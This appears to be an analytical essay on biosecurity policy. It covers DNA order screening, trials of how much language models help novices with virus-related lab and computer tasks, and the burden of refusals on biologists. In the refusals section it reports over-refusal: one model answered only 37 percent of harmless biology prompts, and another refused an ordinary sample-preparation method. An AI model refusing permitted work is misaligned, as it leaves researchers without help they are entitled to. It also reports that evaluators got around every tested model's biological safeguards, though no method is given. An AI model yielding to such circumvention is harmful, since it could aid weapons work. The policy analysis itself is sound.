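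In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software could miss some harmful proteins redesigned with AI, and that an update had fixed most of the weakness. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to be able to buy DNA cheaply and with little delay.

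### How much models help novices

The value of safeguards on models depends on how much the models would help without them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory trial so far, found no significant benefit from access to models. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models with their safety filters turned off.

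Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. People with models got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though the range again included no benefit.

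Over the eight weeks, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models had helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

Forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group to finish. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit. So a large benefit in the laboratory need not mean an equally large increase in danger.

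Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This may help explain the weak result, which many people attribute to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so the 2025 result may be out of date. But if tacit knowledge were the only obstacle, better models might not change much, and only a new trial could show whether better advice leads to more success at the bench.

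Trials using computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the most from them.

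Planning an experiment falls between answering questions and doing laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten people succeeded without a model, about one in three would succeed with one. The institute also reports that novices with a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but gives no success rates.

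Developers' own trials support this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports no significant benefit from Anthropic's Claude 3 in 2024, but in 2025 scores were 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Opus 4 partly because of its trials. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that the newest agents match or exceed experts on computer-based tasks that combine biology with software.

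Not every developer has such evidence before a release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices only wrote plans. Its results were not statistically significant, and the company's laboratory trials are at an early stage. In the trial, Beam gave less help than Kimi K3, an open-weight model. This comparison makes sense for a single release because withholding a model achieves little if people can already get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, they will all hold their models only to the standard of the least restricted one.

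The evidence justifies some caution about AI models. It is weaker on how many more people could now complete an attack, because the large benefits were in answering questions and writing plans. Most of the trials tested novices, and a trained biologist might do more with the same advice.

### What refusals cost biologists

Safeguards that block too many requests slow ordinary research. The nonprofit SecureBio measures this with 542 expert-written prompts sorted into three levels of risk. The lowest level covers harmless biology, including some borderline questions. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model answered only about 37 percent of the harmless prompts until early November 2026, when the figure rose to 57 percent. Scores for most other models were flat. Biologists would probably see fewer refusals in ordinary work, since the test includes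 borderline questions, but failing to answer 43 percent of harmless prompts is still a serious drawback.

In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), two researchers asked several models about an ordinary laboratory method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. One of the researchers, a molecular biologist, rated the best open-weight answers above Opus 5's. The post complains that refusals are erratic, since an earlier Claude model rejected basic questions about DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

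The test for terrorism alarms also applies to refusals. A refusal averts little harm if the user can put the same question to another model, as these researchers did. SecureBio's three levels might reduce the burden of refusals by restricting only a narrow set of the most dangerous topics for everyone. Other sensitive topics would be open to verified researchers, and the rest of biology would be unrestricted.

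### The case for safeguards on models

An AI company may see weeks of planning, while a DNA supplier sees only one order. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, and it blocked them. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that no law required the company to do so. The cases show that a developer can notice worrying work before it reaches a supplier, though they do not establish that anyone was planning an attack.

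Safeguards on an AI model work whichever DNA supplier a plotter would have used, including those that do not screen orders. This matters while American screening rules cover only federally funded buyers. Governments pay little for safeguards because the companies bear most of the cost. The companies can also introduce them without waiting for a law. Safeguards do hinder biologists' work, but better filters and access for verified researchers could reduce the problem.

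Closed models have become harder to misuse, at least in biology. The UK institute's experts needed 10 minutes to get around one system's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for another released six months later. But they got around the safeguards of every system they tested, and nearly 90 percent of the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. Open-weight models are harder to protect because a developer cannot fix copies that other people already have.

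The institute therefore treats safeguards as a way to gain time. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders seeing a capability coming and attackers being able to use it easily. On this view, safeguards and resilience complement each other, because a delay helps little if nobody prepares for what follows. UK AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months. The American screening policy alone was 15 months late, so the delay in writing one rule was longer than such a buffer.

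### What would show displacement

The evidence so far shows only that companies strengthened safeguards on their models while compulsory DNA screening stalled. Proving displacement would require evidence that officials moved money or staff from screening to AI safeguards, that a committee set aside a screening bill to make time for AI, or that officials considered screening less urgent because the models had safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay contains no such evidence. They argue that weak government makes resilience hard to build and restrictions tempting, so one would expect a shortage of resilience even if nobody had proposed restricting AI.

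Budgets are the most promising place to look for evidence that work on AI has displaced DNA screening. AI companies pay for safeguards and DNA suppliers pay for screening, so those costs do not compete. But NIST will have to verify the screening systems, and it also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. A record of biologists leaving the screening work for AI testing, or of NIST funding one at the expense of the other, would be good evidence. No such record seems to be public. Doubt about NIST's funding means that screening may be short of money, but it does not show that the money went to AI.

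The way Congress spent its time gives the claim little support either. The Senate's negotiations on AI safety also stalled in 2026, so Congress passed neither kind of law. Gridlock is a simpler explanation for both failures. The AI talks may still have taken committee time from DNA screening, but only a committee's schedule or testimony from its staff could establish that.

Statements by officials suggest the opposite. Biden's order on AI led to the 2024 screening framework, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for DNA screening at federally funded institutions. Concern about AI seems to have helped put screening on the agenda, even though the policy was still late. Specialists also tend to propose safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders together. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines both with plans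 for detecting and responding to outbreaks.

Displacement could still be affecting later defenses, such as vaccines and hospital preparedness, which are expensive and which few people notice. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and that more money should go to vaccines and to preparing hospitals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain threats. But neglect of these defenses can have causes unrelated to AI. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, a technology that could speed the response to a new virus. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections.
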